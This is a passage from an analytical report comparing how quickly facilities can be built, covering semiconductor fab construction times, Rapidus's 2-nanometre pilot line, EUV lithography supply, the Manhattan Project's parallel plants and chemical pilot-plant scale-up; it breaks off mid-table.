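The best data on construction time come from production plants, which need the same kind of building as a research line, but much larger. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers about 635 plants built on empty sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas.

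Some articles, including TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024), give the last figure as the American one. VerWey's figures for the United States alone are 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s. Over the same period the number of new American plants fell from 55 to 22, so builders may have been losing practice as well as facing more rules.

Exyte gives 38 months for the United States and 19 or 20 for Taiwan, where it says construction costs about half as much. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* breaks these totals into stages, which makes it possible to compare them with VerWey's:

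| Stage | United States | Taiwan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design before construction starts (Exyte) | 14 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Construction (Exyte) | 24 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| **Total (Exyte)** | **38 months** | **19 months** | **19 months** |
| Start of construction to production, 2010–2020 (VerWey) | 30 months | 21 months | 9 months |

Exyte's totals include permits and design, which VerWey leaves out. But for construction alone, Exyte's figures are six to eight months shorter than VerWey's. Exyte may stop counting when a plant can take its first wafers, while VerWey counts until production begins, after further testing. VerWey also averages plants of many sizes, while Exyte describes very large modern ones and may be giving rules of thumb. The only example Blaschitz gave was an unnamed American company's plant in Taiwan, which took about 20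 months. Exyte also sells construction services, including the digital planning that Blaschitz recommended as a remedy. Still, Exyte and VerWey roughly agree on how much longer construction takes in the United States.

### Permits, night shifts and practice

Permits explain at most eight months of Exyte's 19-month gap, and probably less, because the permit stage also includes design. The other 11 months come from construction. Tom's Hardware attributes much of the gap to round-the-clock building in Taiwan, while Blaschitz emphasises experience. He said Taiwanese drawings leave out half the details that Western builders need, because the Taiwanese crews do this work every day. Neither source measures the two effects separately.

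Building a plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to Blaschitz. Finishing in 24 months would take roughly 8,000 to 10,000 full-time workers, and finishing in 13 months would take 14,000 to 19,000 if the total hours stayed the same. Paying for night shifts would help only if the builder could find thousands more electricians, pipefitters and other specialists. Several plants under construction at once would compete for the same people.

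*Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that delay can cost a large project up to 5% a year, or about $1 billion for a $20 billion plant. Overtime that added a fifth to the price of a $5 billion building could therefore break even if it saved a year. American companies mostly don't build this way, which suggests that a shortage of workers or restrictions on night work matter more than the cost.

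Permits can take a long time even when nobody objects to the plant. A 2017 report by the US president's science advisers, which CSIS cites, found that permitting could take 12 to 18 months for large plants, mainly because of air-quality rules. Federal money can add another review, because the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund. The most detailed kind of study took an average of 4.5 years. About 90% of proposals are exempt from detailed study, but CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* says that chip plants would not qualify for the exemption.

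The subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 could have delayed the plants they were meant to support by subjecting them to federal review. Congress opened a faster permitting track to chip projects that August and exempted some subsidised plants from the review in 2024. The plants still needed ordinary air permits.

Another reform, flexible air permits, might help research lines more than production plants. Intel's plant in Aloha, Oregon, had a permit that let the company change equipment without a new review, as long as emissions stayed under an agreed limit. VerWey reports that Intel made 150 to 200 changes this way and saved hundreds of business days. Engineers on a research line often change machines and chemicals, so a permit that covers only one fixed set of equipment could delay them repeatedly.

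Governments can also prepare sites before anyone needs them. Singapore has industrial estates with power and roads already in place, and some buildings there have chilled water, gas supplies and floors designed to limit vibration. A country that expected to need many research lines could put up such buildings in advance, at a modest cost compared with that of the machines.

### Rapidus, from an empty field to working transistors

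Rapidus is trying to make "2-nanometre" chips, the most advanced generation now in mass production. The name refers to the generation, not the size of any particular part. In these chips' transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, wraps all the way around the channel the current flows through. Japan had not made chips close to this level for many years, so Rapidus had to build the line and train its engineers at the same time.

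| Date | Step | Months since groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Founders set up the company | 13 months before |
| September 2023 | Groundbreaking in Chitose, Hokkaido | 0 |
| December 2024 | The main lithography machine arrives in the finished cleanroom | 15 |
| April 2025 | First exposure on that machine; pilot line starts | 19 |
| June 2025 | More than 200 machines connected | 21 |
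| July 2025 | Company announces working test transistors | 22 |
| Summer 2026 | Working memory cells due; reportedly still missing in November | about 34 |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Planned start of production for the first chips | 49 to 54 |

Most of these dates come from AEI's *Rapidus Achieves New Milestone With 2nm Prototype*. The 19 months from groundbreaking to the pilot line match VerWey's average of 584 days for Japan, although his average covers the time to production. The first valid result came 22 months after groundbreaking and almost three years after the company's founding.

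Rapidus saved time by overlapping its work in two ways. It coordinated construction, cleanroom preparation and the delivery of the lithography machine on one compressed schedule, according to Jacobs's *Japan wants back into the chip race*. Meanwhile, about 150 of its engineers were learning the process in the United States from IBM, which had announced a 2-nanometre process in 2021. About half had returned to Japan by June 2025, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025). If Rapidus had waited for the building before training anyone, its first transistors would almost certainly have come later. IBM's work also gave the engineers a result to compare with their own.

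Rapidus has needed far more money than the first announcements suggested. In March 2024 the Government of Japan (2024) reported support of ¥330 billion, or about $2 billion. By April 2026 total support since fiscal 2022 had reached ¥2.45 trillion (about $16 billion), according to The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production*. Other published totals differ in what they include. Digital Today's *Japan to inject about 6 trillion won into Rapidus* gives ¥2.35 trillion and counts ¥250 billion of government share purchases separately, while Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* gives about ¥2.9 trillion, including support planned through fiscal 2027.

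Rapidus expects to need about ¥5 trillion ($32 billion) to reach stable production and ¥7 trillion ($45 billion) in all. Neither figure is for the pilot line alone, because the company plans to turn that line into a production plant that starts at about 6,000 wafers a month and grows to 25,000.

### What has held Rapidus up since 2025

By spring 2026 Rapidus's test transistors were meeting their electrical targets, according to TechSpot's *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*. Engineers then had to combine transistors into SRAM cells, the small memory circuits that hold data a processor needs quickly. An advanced chip contains hundreds of millions of these cells, and a tiny manufacturing error can stop one from working. Making working SRAM is considerably harder than making the transistors, according to Shilov (2026) in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm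 node*.

Bloomberg reported in November 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that Rapidus had still not made a working SRAM cell, which it had needed by the summer to stay on schedule. They said the company was also still trying to control dust and particles in its cleanroom, about two years after builders finished the room. Rapidus said it still aimed to start production between October 2027 and March 2028 but would not discuss technical details, according to UDN's *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻*.

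Two weeks later Rapidus postponed production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later. The company said that customers wanted more demanding specifications because of advances in AI (CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*). According to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), the Nikkei newspaper reported that staff had to revise the design kit for high-performance chips, the files that show customers what the line can make. Changing requirements could explain this delay without any trouble in the cleanroom, but they would not explain a missing memory cell, and both accounts may be true.

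Construction no longer limits the schedule. Japan approved another ¥631.5 billion in April 2026, mainly to refine the prototypes, and the memory cells were reportedly still late. The money may have prevented a longer delay, but the case shows that a government can pay for a cleanroom and 200 machines in under two years and then have to wait at least as long for a reliable recipe. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, has spent decades improving its recipes.

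### Sharing a line that already exists

Rapidus's engineers trained at Albany NanoTech, a research complex in New York State where IBM and other companies share cleanrooms. Rapidus also joined the partner programme of imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2023. This gave Rapidus access to imec's pilot line two years before its own opened.

Expanding these institutes costs billions, even though they already have buildings and experienced staff. In 2024 imec announced a €2.5 billion pilot line for chips beyond the 2-nanometre generation, with €1.4 billion coming from public sources. In December 2023 New York announced a $10 billion plan, including $1 billion from the state, for a centre in Albany built around the newest type of lithography machine. These totals cover research programmes as well as buildings and equipment, so they don't show what it would cost someone else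 to buy a similar line.

Using existing space can greatly shorten the wait. In October 2024 the US government chose Albany for a national centre where researchers could use advanced lithography machines, with expected federal funding of $825 million. The centre was able to open about nine months later, in July 2025, because Albany already had working cleanrooms. A university that starts with a new building takes much longer. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced its $400 million nanotechnology building, MIT.nano, in April 2014, opened it in October 2018 and continued installing instruments after that. Its shared cleanrooms serve many fields but could not make a 2-nanometre processor.

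The Albany centre was part of a research network planned under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside about $11 billion for research and $39 billion for plant subsidies. Officials also chose Sunnyvale, California, for a design centre and Tempe, Arizona, for a prototyping line. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that was to run the network, saying that the previous administration had set it up unlawfully. By then the Albany centre was open and provided access to existing cleanrooms, but the Arizona line still needed a new building.

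### The machine with one supplier

The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which can print finer patterns than older machines because its light has a shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. It sold about 40 to 55 a year from 2022 to 2025, at an average of roughly €200 million each.

Rapidus received its machine (Rapidus 2024) 28 months after its founding, so it waited at most that long, and probably less because it is unlikely to have ordered on its first day. VerWey quotes ASML as saying that one machine travels in 40 freight containers on three cargo planes and 20 trucks. After delivery, Rapidus took three and a half months to install the machine and make the first exposure, on 1 April 2025. According to Semiconductor Digest, the company had installed everything it needed to start the pilot line by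 the end of March 2025, so other machines seem to have been less of a problem.

Research lines use only a small part of these machines' capacity. Jacobs writes that the model Rapidus bought can process hundreds of wafers an hour. At 200 an hour, a machine running without a break could make 144,000 exposures a month, enough for 7,200 wafers if each needs 20 exposures. A research line that runs 500 wafers a month would use about 7% of that capacity but would still have to buy a whole machine.

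A thousand separate research lines would need a thousand EUV machines, or about 20 years of ASML's output at 50 a year, even if production plants bought none. A few shared lines running day and night could do the same number of exposures with far fewer machines. But teams would have to queue, and competitors may not want to work in the same building.

Production plants are buying many EUV machines. TSMC and Samsung both started mass production of 2-nanometre chips in 2025. TSMC has also twice upgraded the plans for its second plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which now call for a 3-nanometre process that relies on EUV. By the arithmetic above, Rapidus would need at least four machines to make 25,000 wafers a month. A plant with a large customer can earn back the price of a machine faster than a research institute can, so in a research boom, institutes would probably have to outbid these companies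 or rely on governments to reserve machines.

ASML could make more machines, but it depends on specialised suppliers, including the German company Zeiss for the mirrors that focus the light. As with the laboratory instruments discussed earlier, raising output means expanding the suppliers' factories. Money committed now would mostly buy machines that arrive years later.

The next generation of machines, called "High-NA" EUV, is even scarcer. These machines collect light over a wider angle, which lets them print finer details, and cost around €350 million each. The first commercial one weighs 165 tons. It went to Intel's development plant in Hillsboro, Oregon, where technicians had finished installing it and started calibration by April 2024, according to Intel's *Press Kit*. Tom's Hardware reports that imec considers these machines necessary for printing the finest layers of 1.4-nanometre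 chips in a single exposure. Rapidus planned to start developing such chips in 2026 and to mass-produce them around 2029.

Many experiments need neither kind of machine. Researchers can test new materials and sensors with older lithography, or draw very fine patterns with an electron beam. The beam traces the pattern bit by bit, which is too slow for a factory but fast enough for a few test devices. The shortage would mainly affect research that must demonstrate a complete, working advanced chip.

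### Why a second line does not give a faster answer

The reports of missing memory cells came 19 months after the pilot line started in April 2025. That is a short time for this work, because each complete test takes so long. *Микроэлектроника* (2026), from the Russian industry site MForum.ru, gives the usual time for a wafer to pass through a line as up to 120 days. Rapidus, a newcomer, promises 50 days for ordinary orders and 15 for urgent ones, but these are sales targets reported by a minor outlet and may be optimistic.

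| Time for one pass through the line | Full passes in 19 months | Time for ten passes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 4 | 40 months |
| 50 days | 11 | 16 months |
| 15 days | 38 | 5 months |

At the slowest speed, an engineer who needs the result of one pass before choosing the next recipe gets four attempts in 19 months, no matter how many lines she has. She can overlap the attempts by starting new wafers before the old ones finish, but then she has to choose the new recipes without the latest results.

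Wafers spend much of the 120 days waiting. They queue for busy machines, and some machines process many wafers at once, so the first to arrive may wait for a full load. Rapidus instead processes wafers one at a time. The machines for this cost more and run more slowly, according to Shilov in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, but the company expects fewer defects. Engineers can also give each wafer a slightly different recipe and learn more from a single pass.

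Extra machines can shorten the time wafers spend waiting, but each wafer still has to go through all its steps in order. A line that runs mostly empty has short queues. Urgent wafers can also skip the queue, but only while they are rare, because otherwise they queue behind each other. A research programme could get wafers back sooner by keeping its lines underused, but that would worsen the shortage of lithography machines.

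Engineers avoid running wafers through the full process where they can. To test a new way of etching one layer, they may build only the few layers around it and measure those, which can take days instead of months. But they can't test whether a memory cell stores data until its transistors and wiring are in place, and a fault in an early layer may not show up until then.

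## The Manhattan Project's parallel plants

Rapidus built one line and has been waiting for one recipe to work. The managers of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs, also had no proven recipe, so they built plants for several recipes at once. President Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, and the first bomb test took place about two and a half years later, on 16 July 1945.

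### Four routes to bomb material

A fission bomb needs kilograms of a material whose atoms split and release enough neutrons to split their neighbours almost instantly. In 1942 the two candidates were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain the reaction. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them using a difference in weight of about 1%. A reactor can make plutonium from uranium-238, and chemists can then extract the plutonium because it is a different element.

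The project eventually used four methods:

- Electromagnetic separation, at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms bend more sharply and land in a separate collector.
- Gaseous diffusion, at Oak Ridge's K-25 plant. Pumps push a uranium gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules get through slightly more easily, so the plant repeats the step thousands of times.
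- Thermal diffusion, at Oak Ridge's S-50 plant. A liquid uranium compound fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter form collects near the hot wall and rises.
- Plutonium production, first in the X-10 pilot reactor at Oak Ridge and then in three large reactors at Hanford, in Washington State.

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes how the project's leaders chose which methods to develop. In May 1942 the scientists in charge of the research compared electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion, reactors and the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. They couldn't tell which was best, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production. Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took over the project that September, told the reactor designers in Chicago that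 a wrong decision was better than none, and that they should pursue several designs if none stood out, because time was worth more than money.

The committees dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 because vibration kept breaking parts of the test machines. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *William J. Wilcox Jr.'s Interview*, however, the Oak Ridge historian calls the centrifuge the most advanced of the four methods, with a working pilot plant at a New Jersey refinery where machines occasionally blew up. Decades later, the centrifuge became the standard way to enrich uranium.

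The experts were wrong about other methods too. They rejected thermal diffusion in 1942 because they thought it would take too long, but Groves ordered a plant for it two years later. A review in December 1942 ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that electromagnetic separation could make enough uranium to matter, but the electromagnetic plant produced enriched uranium a year before the gaseous diffusion plant. No one had run any of these processes at scale, so the rankings were mostly guesses, and relying only on the top-ranked process would have been a mistake.

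### What each plant cost and when it worked

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives each site's spending through 1945, with construction and operation combined. Most of the dates below come from Gosling, and the K-25 dates come from the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*.

| Plant | Cost | Construction began | First ran | First useful output | Months from start to output |
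|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 (electromagnetic) | $478 million | February 1943 | October 1943, in tests | about 200 grams of partly enriched uranium by the end of February 1944 | 12 |
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | $512 million | May 1943 | April 1944, in tests without usable barriers | partly enriched uranium from February 1945 | about 20 |
| S-50 (thermal diffusion) | $16 million | ordered June 1944 | winter of 1944–45, in part | slightly enriched uranium; complete by March 1945 | about 9, from the order |
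| X-10 (pilot reactor) | $27 million, including its laboratories | February 1943 | 4 November 1943 | plutonium by the end of November 1943 | 9 |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | August 1943 | 27 September 1944 | plutonium delivered on 2 February 1945 | 17 |

The whole project cost $1.9 billion by this count, or $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. Gosling gives a higher total of about $2.2 billion. At the Y-12 plant, construction cost $303 million and operation cost another $237 million by the end of 1946, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant*.

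### Building before the process worked

A chemical company would normally prove a process in the laboratory, build a pilot plant, learn from it and only then design the factory. In November 1942 the project's managers decided to go straight from research to full-scale plants for the three remaining methods. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plants on 1 December 1942. The first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago the next day, at a power of half a watt.

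DuPont still wanted a pilot plant for plutonium, and it broke ground on X-10 in February 1943. By the end of that month it had also settled on the basic design for Hanford. X-10 used air for cooling because DuPont had expected to cool Hanford with helium, another gas, but the company then chose water instead. Builders started on the first Hanford reactor's cooling plant in August 1943, more than two months before X-10 first ran.

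If DuPont had waited until X-10 was running in November 1943 before choosing the Hanford design, and every later step had taken as long as it did, the first Hanford plutonium would have arrived in October 1945. That is about eight months later than it actually arrived, and after Japan's surrender in August.

X-10 came too late to guide the reactor design, but it was still useful. Hanford's chemists planned to use bismuth phosphate to carry plutonium through both stages of extraction. Tests at the pilot plant showed that it didn't suit the second stage, so Hanford switched to another compound for that stage. The reactor also made the first plutonium samples big enough for the bomb designers at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to study. These contained a form of plutonium that would have set off the planned gun-type bomb too early, before its two pieces came together. In July 1944 the designers abandoned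 that bomb and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Without X-10 they would probably have discovered the problem only when Hanford's plutonium arrived, about seven months later. The pilot plant was well worth its price of $27 million, or 1.4% of the project's cost.

The Y-12 plant also had a pilot building, but workers completed it in March 1943, a month after construction of the main plant started. Engineers used it to improve machines that the project was already building, according to Y-12's *This month in history*. The plant's planned size also changed. In December 1942, the goal went from making 100 grams to making 100 grams a day, according to a history published by Y-12, which is now a federal nuclear weapons site. After Los Alamos warned in July 1943 that a bomb might need three times as much material as expected, Groves doubled the plant's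 size.

The order of work at K-25 was the riskiest. Its designers had drawn a general layout by March 1943 but couldn't finish the design, because no one had made a barrier that worked. The builders started with the power station, partly because its generators had a long lead time. They also knew they could sell it to the region's public electricity company if gaseous diffusion failed. In 1944, the station's steam could also heat the pipes of S-50, the thermal diffusion plant, so S-50 could be built quickly and very cheaply.

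### What the haste cost

In January 1943 Groves demanded that the first "racetrack" at Y-12, an oval of 96 tanks with magnets between them, be running by 1 July. It missed that date and a later one of 1 November. Tests in late October showed that the magnet coils were leaking electricity, according to Y-12's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*. Tanks also leaked, welds failed and operators made mistakes. For weeks hardly any machine held a steady beam.

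Groves shut the racetrack down on 15 December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer for cleaning because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had been causing short circuits. The second racetrack started in mid-January and was nearly as unreliable. The first four did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

A pilot plant would probably have exposed some of these faults, but it would have had to run before construction of the main plant began. The first racetrack took about eight months to build and begin testing. If the managers had waited for one racetrack to work before starting the others, they would probably have lost more than the four months they lost to the faults.

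The barrier at K-25 caused a longer delay. It had to resist a corrosive gas and have millions of tiny holes in every square inch, and manufacturers couldn't make enough of it to specification. In late summer 1943 the managers reduced the plant's role, cancelling the most difficult part and planning to send the plant's partly enriched uranium to Y-12 for final enrichment. They chose a barrier in January 1944 but were not close to solving the problem until late that year. Groves ordered a crash programme and planned to produce so much barrier that even a low success rate would yield enough. Workers had the first stages of the plant ready for testing by April 1944, but without proper barriers. The buildings therefore had months of slack, and hurrying the first ones probably didn't bring production forward. K-25 cost five times its original estimate of $100 million.

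The first reactor at Hanford started on 27 September 1944 and ran well for three hours. Then its power unexpectedly began to fall, and by the next evening it had stopped. It started again the following morning, but its power dropped again. The physicists eventually realised that the reaction was creating a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. X-10 had run at much lower power, which is probably why no one had noticed the effect there.

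Operators could overcome the xenon by loading more uranium, because DuPont had included many spare tubes in the design, over the objections of scientists who thought this too cautious. Adding tubes after start-up would have been very difficult, because radiation made much of the reactor impossible to reach. The first batch of uranium came out on Christmas Day. Extra capacity like this was a cheap alternative to testing, since the engineers didn't need to know in advance what would go wrong.

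Several plants soon became obsolete. By autumn 1945 K-25 was producing far more than its designers had predicted, according to the Department of Energy's *Gaseous Diffusion*, and for the rest of the Cold War gaseous diffusion was the only method the United States used to enrich uranium. Groves's staff closed S-50 in September 1945, six months after finishing it. By the end of 1946 workers had dismantled 15 of Y-12's 17 racetracks. The project also spent $27 million on plants to make heavy water as a possible substitute for the graphite in the reactors, but the Hanford reactors never needed it. A second gaseous diffusion plant, K-27, was meant for the war but opened in January 1946, months after the war ended.

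Most of this spending helped produce a bomb sooner, which was the priority in 1943. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from Y-12's racetracks, and K-25 and S-50 supplied partly enriched material for them to finish. Building K-25 alone would have cost less, but it would have produced no enriched uranium before February 1945.

### Different methods and identical copies

Building several plants at once can increase output or raise the chance that at least one plant works. Suppose a method has a 40% chance of working in time. Four identical plants that use it will produce four times as much as one if the method works, but the chance of success is still 40%, because if the method fails, all four fail. Four plants using different methods, each with a 40% chance, have an 87% chance that at least one works, assuming their failures are independent, but perhaps only one of them will produce anything.

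The Manhattan Project's main strategy was to back different methods. When Roosevelt approved the plan, his advisers could not say which method would work, and the three biggest plants each used a different one. Engineers also built copies within each plant to get enough material. Y-12 had nine racetracks for the first step of enrichment and eight for the second, Hanford had three reactors, and K-25 linked 2,892 similar stages in series.

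Copying a plant before anyone has debugged the original can repeat its faults. The second racetrack at Y-12 had much the same electrical faults as the first. But each racetrack could work alone and start producing as soon as it was ready, while gaseous diffusion could deliver nothing until nearly the whole plant worked. James Conant, the chemist who helped lead the project, recognised this advantage in 1942 and argued for keeping the electromagnetic method, even though the reviewers preferred gaseous diffusion. By the winter of 1944–45 all the first-stage racetracks were running and becoming more reliable, because the staff had learned to maintain them.

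The parallel plants also gave less protection against failure as they started to depend on one another. By 1945 S-50 and K-25 were both feeding Y-12, so a serious failure at Y-12 would have stopped the uranium bomb whatever the others produced. The only independent alternative was plutonium, which in summer 1944 depended on an implosion design that seemed unlikely to work. Both succeeded within weeks of each other. The July 1945 test and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, and the Hiroshima bomb used uranium.

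A government that builds a thousand copies of one robotic laboratory is repeating a single design, as Groves did with the calutron racetracks at Oak Ridge. It gets many more results if the design is sound, but any fault in the design will be in every laboratory. If no one yet knows which kind of laboratory gives reliable results, the government would do better to build a few of several kinds first.

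### The conditions that made it possible

Groves had advantages few builders have had since. Within two days of taking over, he had chosen the Oak Ridge site and obtained a higher priority rating, which put the project ahead of other buyers of scarce materials. Copper was so scarce that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets at Y-12. Even so, the plant ran short of electronic tubes, generators and other equipment.

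The project could also hire companies that had built big plants before. DuPont agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar, partly because of accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War. It promised to leave the bomb business afterwards and gave the government its patents. In return it insisted on full control of the plutonium work at Oak Ridge. The engineering firm Stone & Webster built Y-12, and the chemical company Tennessee Eastman ran it. Chrysler made vessels for K-25, and some other suppliers had to build new factories first.

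The plants needed tens of thousands of workers. Y-12 had almost 12,000 construction workers at its peak in July 1944 and almost 22,000 operating staff in August 1945. K-25 had another 12,000 operating staff. Planners first designed the town of Oak Ridge for about 13,000 people, but it had 75,000 by September 1945. Hanford reached 50,000 in summer 1944, though many of the early arrivals disliked the tents and barracks and left. Turnover fell when DuPont and the army offered better pay and facilities.

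Acquiring land took weeks. At Oak Ridge, the government acquired 59,000 acres, and about 3,000 residents left. The search for the Hanford site began on 16 December 1942, and Groves approved the choice a month later. Many landowners there rejected the army's offers and went to court. The officer in charge settled out of court because time mattered more than money. By comparison, the Boston laboratory described earlier received its first Ebola samples more than 12 years after the federal decision.

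Nobody outside the government could object to the plants, because few people knew what they were for. Many workers found out from the radio after the bombing of Hiroshima. Gosling calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let managers make decisions without the usual political considerations. It also prevented public review of the long-term risks. Hanford stored its most radioactive waste in underground tanks, which the government is still cleaning up.

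### What money could not hurry

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief adviser on wartime science, estimated that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. His report itemised about $500 million of spending. The final cost was roughly four times that, and the first test came just after the period he gave. The extra money kept the project close to schedule when the methods went wrong and more material was needed, but it didn't bring the finish forward.

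The Manhattan Project had enough money to build Hanford's first reactor and its chemical separation plants at the same time, but not enough workers. In summer 1943 DuPont, which also lacked final drawings for the separation plants, stopped work on them to concentrate on the reactor. By the end of the year it had dug two huge holes for the plants.

Physical processes also limited the speed. Uranium has to spend time in a reactor before it contains enough plutonium to extract. It then has to sit for several weeks while the most intense radioactivity fades before chemical extraction can start. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium 18 weeks after the first reactor started. The xenon problem caused some of that delay, but starting a second and third reactor on the same day would have produced more plutonium without delivering the first of it any sooner.

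Research was the hardest part to speed up. Adding people to the barrier problem probably helped, but no one could have said in 1943 how many would be enough. Spending on the whole project had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, but Y-12 was unreliable, K-25 had no proper barrier and the plutonium gun had just failed. Gosling writes that only the most optimistic people involved would have predicted a bomb by August 1945.

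### How far the precedent carries over

The project is often cited as proof that a determined government can do almost anything quickly. One argument for this is that it was cheap relative to the economy. Spending peaked at $1.2 billion a year, about half a percent of American output in 1944, which was roughly $220 billion. By Brookings' figures, the project cost about 0.6% of what the United States spent on the war, and less than a third of what it spent on tanks. Half a percent of American output today would be about $150 billion a year. That would buy a thousand copies of the $47 million robotic laboratory in about four months, excluding the cost of building work. At the same rate, it would take ten years to buy the machines for the thousand chip research lines discussed earlier, which would cost $1.5 trillion.

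Most new laboratories would also be technically easier to build than the Manhattan Project's plants. Groves's engineers had to scale up plutonium extraction from a laboratory experiment by a factor of about a billion, while a company copying a robotic laboratory starts with a design that already works. The project went from a half-watt reactor to a plutonium bomb in under three years, so copying a known facility ought to take less time.

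But the project's share of output understates how much it took from particular supplies. It used the largest chemical and electrical companies in the country and still ran short of skilled workers, tubes and copper. Wartime officials could tell other buyers to wait. A government now could give the same priority to a small number of laboratories, but a thousand at once would compete mostly with each other. The army could also replace copper with silver from government vaults because both conduct electricity well, but governments hold no substitute for an EUV lithography machine.

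The project also differed in scale, since it built one plant of each main kind and needed only enough material for a few bombs, four by August 1945 on Brookings' count. It is evidence of how quickly the first example of something can be built, but little evidence of how quickly a thousand more can follow. Its success was also easy to judge, because the first test bomb would either explode or not, whereas a new biology laboratory can produce wrong results for months before anyone notices.

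Finally, the project is famous because it succeeded, and it came close to failing. It relied on spare tubes that a cautious contractor had added, and Groves learned about thermal diffusion in April 1944 only because Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, wrote to him about a navy experiment. If the war had ended a few months earlier, historians might cite the plants as an example of a government spending $2 billion on methods it didn't understand.

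A company or government could overlap the work today, as DuPont did at Hanford, because doing so needs no wartime powers. The land, the secrecy and the priority over other buyers are much harder to reproduce, and without them the schedule would have been longer.

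## Pilot plants for chemicals, batteries and fermentation

In peacetime, a chemical company can usually wait for a pilot plant before it designs a factory, as DuPont could not when it designed Hanford during the war. Waiting is useful because a process that works in a flask often fails in a factory. In the laboratory, the ingredients are pure and an expert watches the flask, while a pilot plant runs the process for weeks on the raw materials a factory would buy. In *Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot*, Gertenbach and Cooper (2009) advise designing the pilot plant as a smaller version of the factory, not a larger version of the laboratory apparatus. Gertenbach and Cooper work for Hazen Research, a Colorado company that runs pilot plants for clients.

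### What changes in a larger tank

Many reactions give off heat, and a simple tank loses most of it through its wall. Doubling every dimension of a tank multiplies its volume by eight but its wall area by only four. In this example, three upright tanks, each as tall as it is wide, hold microbes that give off 10 watts per litre. The side wall of each tank passes 300 watts per square metre for every degree by which the coolant is colder than the contents.

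| Tank | Side wall per litre | How much colder the coolant must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 369 cm² | 1°C |
| 10,000 litres | 17 cm² | 19°C |
| 200,000 litres | 6 cm² | 53°C |

If the microbes grow at 37°C, the largest tank needs coolant at −16°C, a problem that doesn't show up in a one-litre vessel. Engineers can fit cooling coils inside the tank, or feed the microbes more slowly so that they give off less heat but also make less product.

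Mixing also gets harder with scale. Sugar spreads through a stirred flask almost at once but can take a minute or more to spread through a large tank, so microbes near the inlet get too much while others starve.

Impurities take longer to appear because they build up as factories reuse water and solvents to save money. If each pass through the process adds one unit of an impurity and the plant recycles 95% of the liquid, the impurity rises towards 20 units, where the discarded 5% removes as much as each pass adds. A chemist who starts every batch with fresh solvent sees only one unit. The plant needs about 45 passes to reach 90% of the final level, so if a pass takes a day, engineers have to run it for more than six weeks to see most of the effect.

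Raw materials can also cause problems. Gertenbach and Cooper describe microbes that researchers choose because they perform well on laboratory-grade sugar. Sugar from wood contains substances that can slow the microbes' growth, and other microbes can contaminate the tank.

A calculation can reveal some scale-up problems without a pilot plant. Researchers who make diesel from algae often concentrate the cells in a centrifuge, and some assume that a factory could do the same. Gertenbach and Cooper calculate that a medium-sized factory would have to process 320,000 gallons of pond water a minute (about 20 cubic metres a second). They quote a cost of $1,000 to $1,500 per dry ton of algae for the centrifuges, or roughly $25 to $35 per gallon of fuel if the algae are 15% oil. AI systems could catch many such errors before anyone builds a plant. Predicting how an untested microbe responds to a particular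 batch of wood sugar would be harder for them.

### One large plant or many small ones

Engineers often estimate the cost of a larger plant with the six-tenths rule:

cost₂ = cost₁ × (size₂ / size₁)^0.6

The exponent is below one partly because the amount of steel in a tank depends on its wall area, which grows more slowly than its volume. The cost of design work and control systems grows even more slowly. The rule is rough, and the exponent varies with the equipment.

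If cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6, a plant with ten times the capacity of a $20 million plant would cost about $80 million. Ten copies of the original would cost $200 million, or about $160 million if builders learned enough to cut the cost of the next plant by 10% with each doubling of the number built.

| Increase in capacity | One larger plant | Identical copies, no learning | Identical copies, 10% saved per doubling |
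|---|---|---|---|
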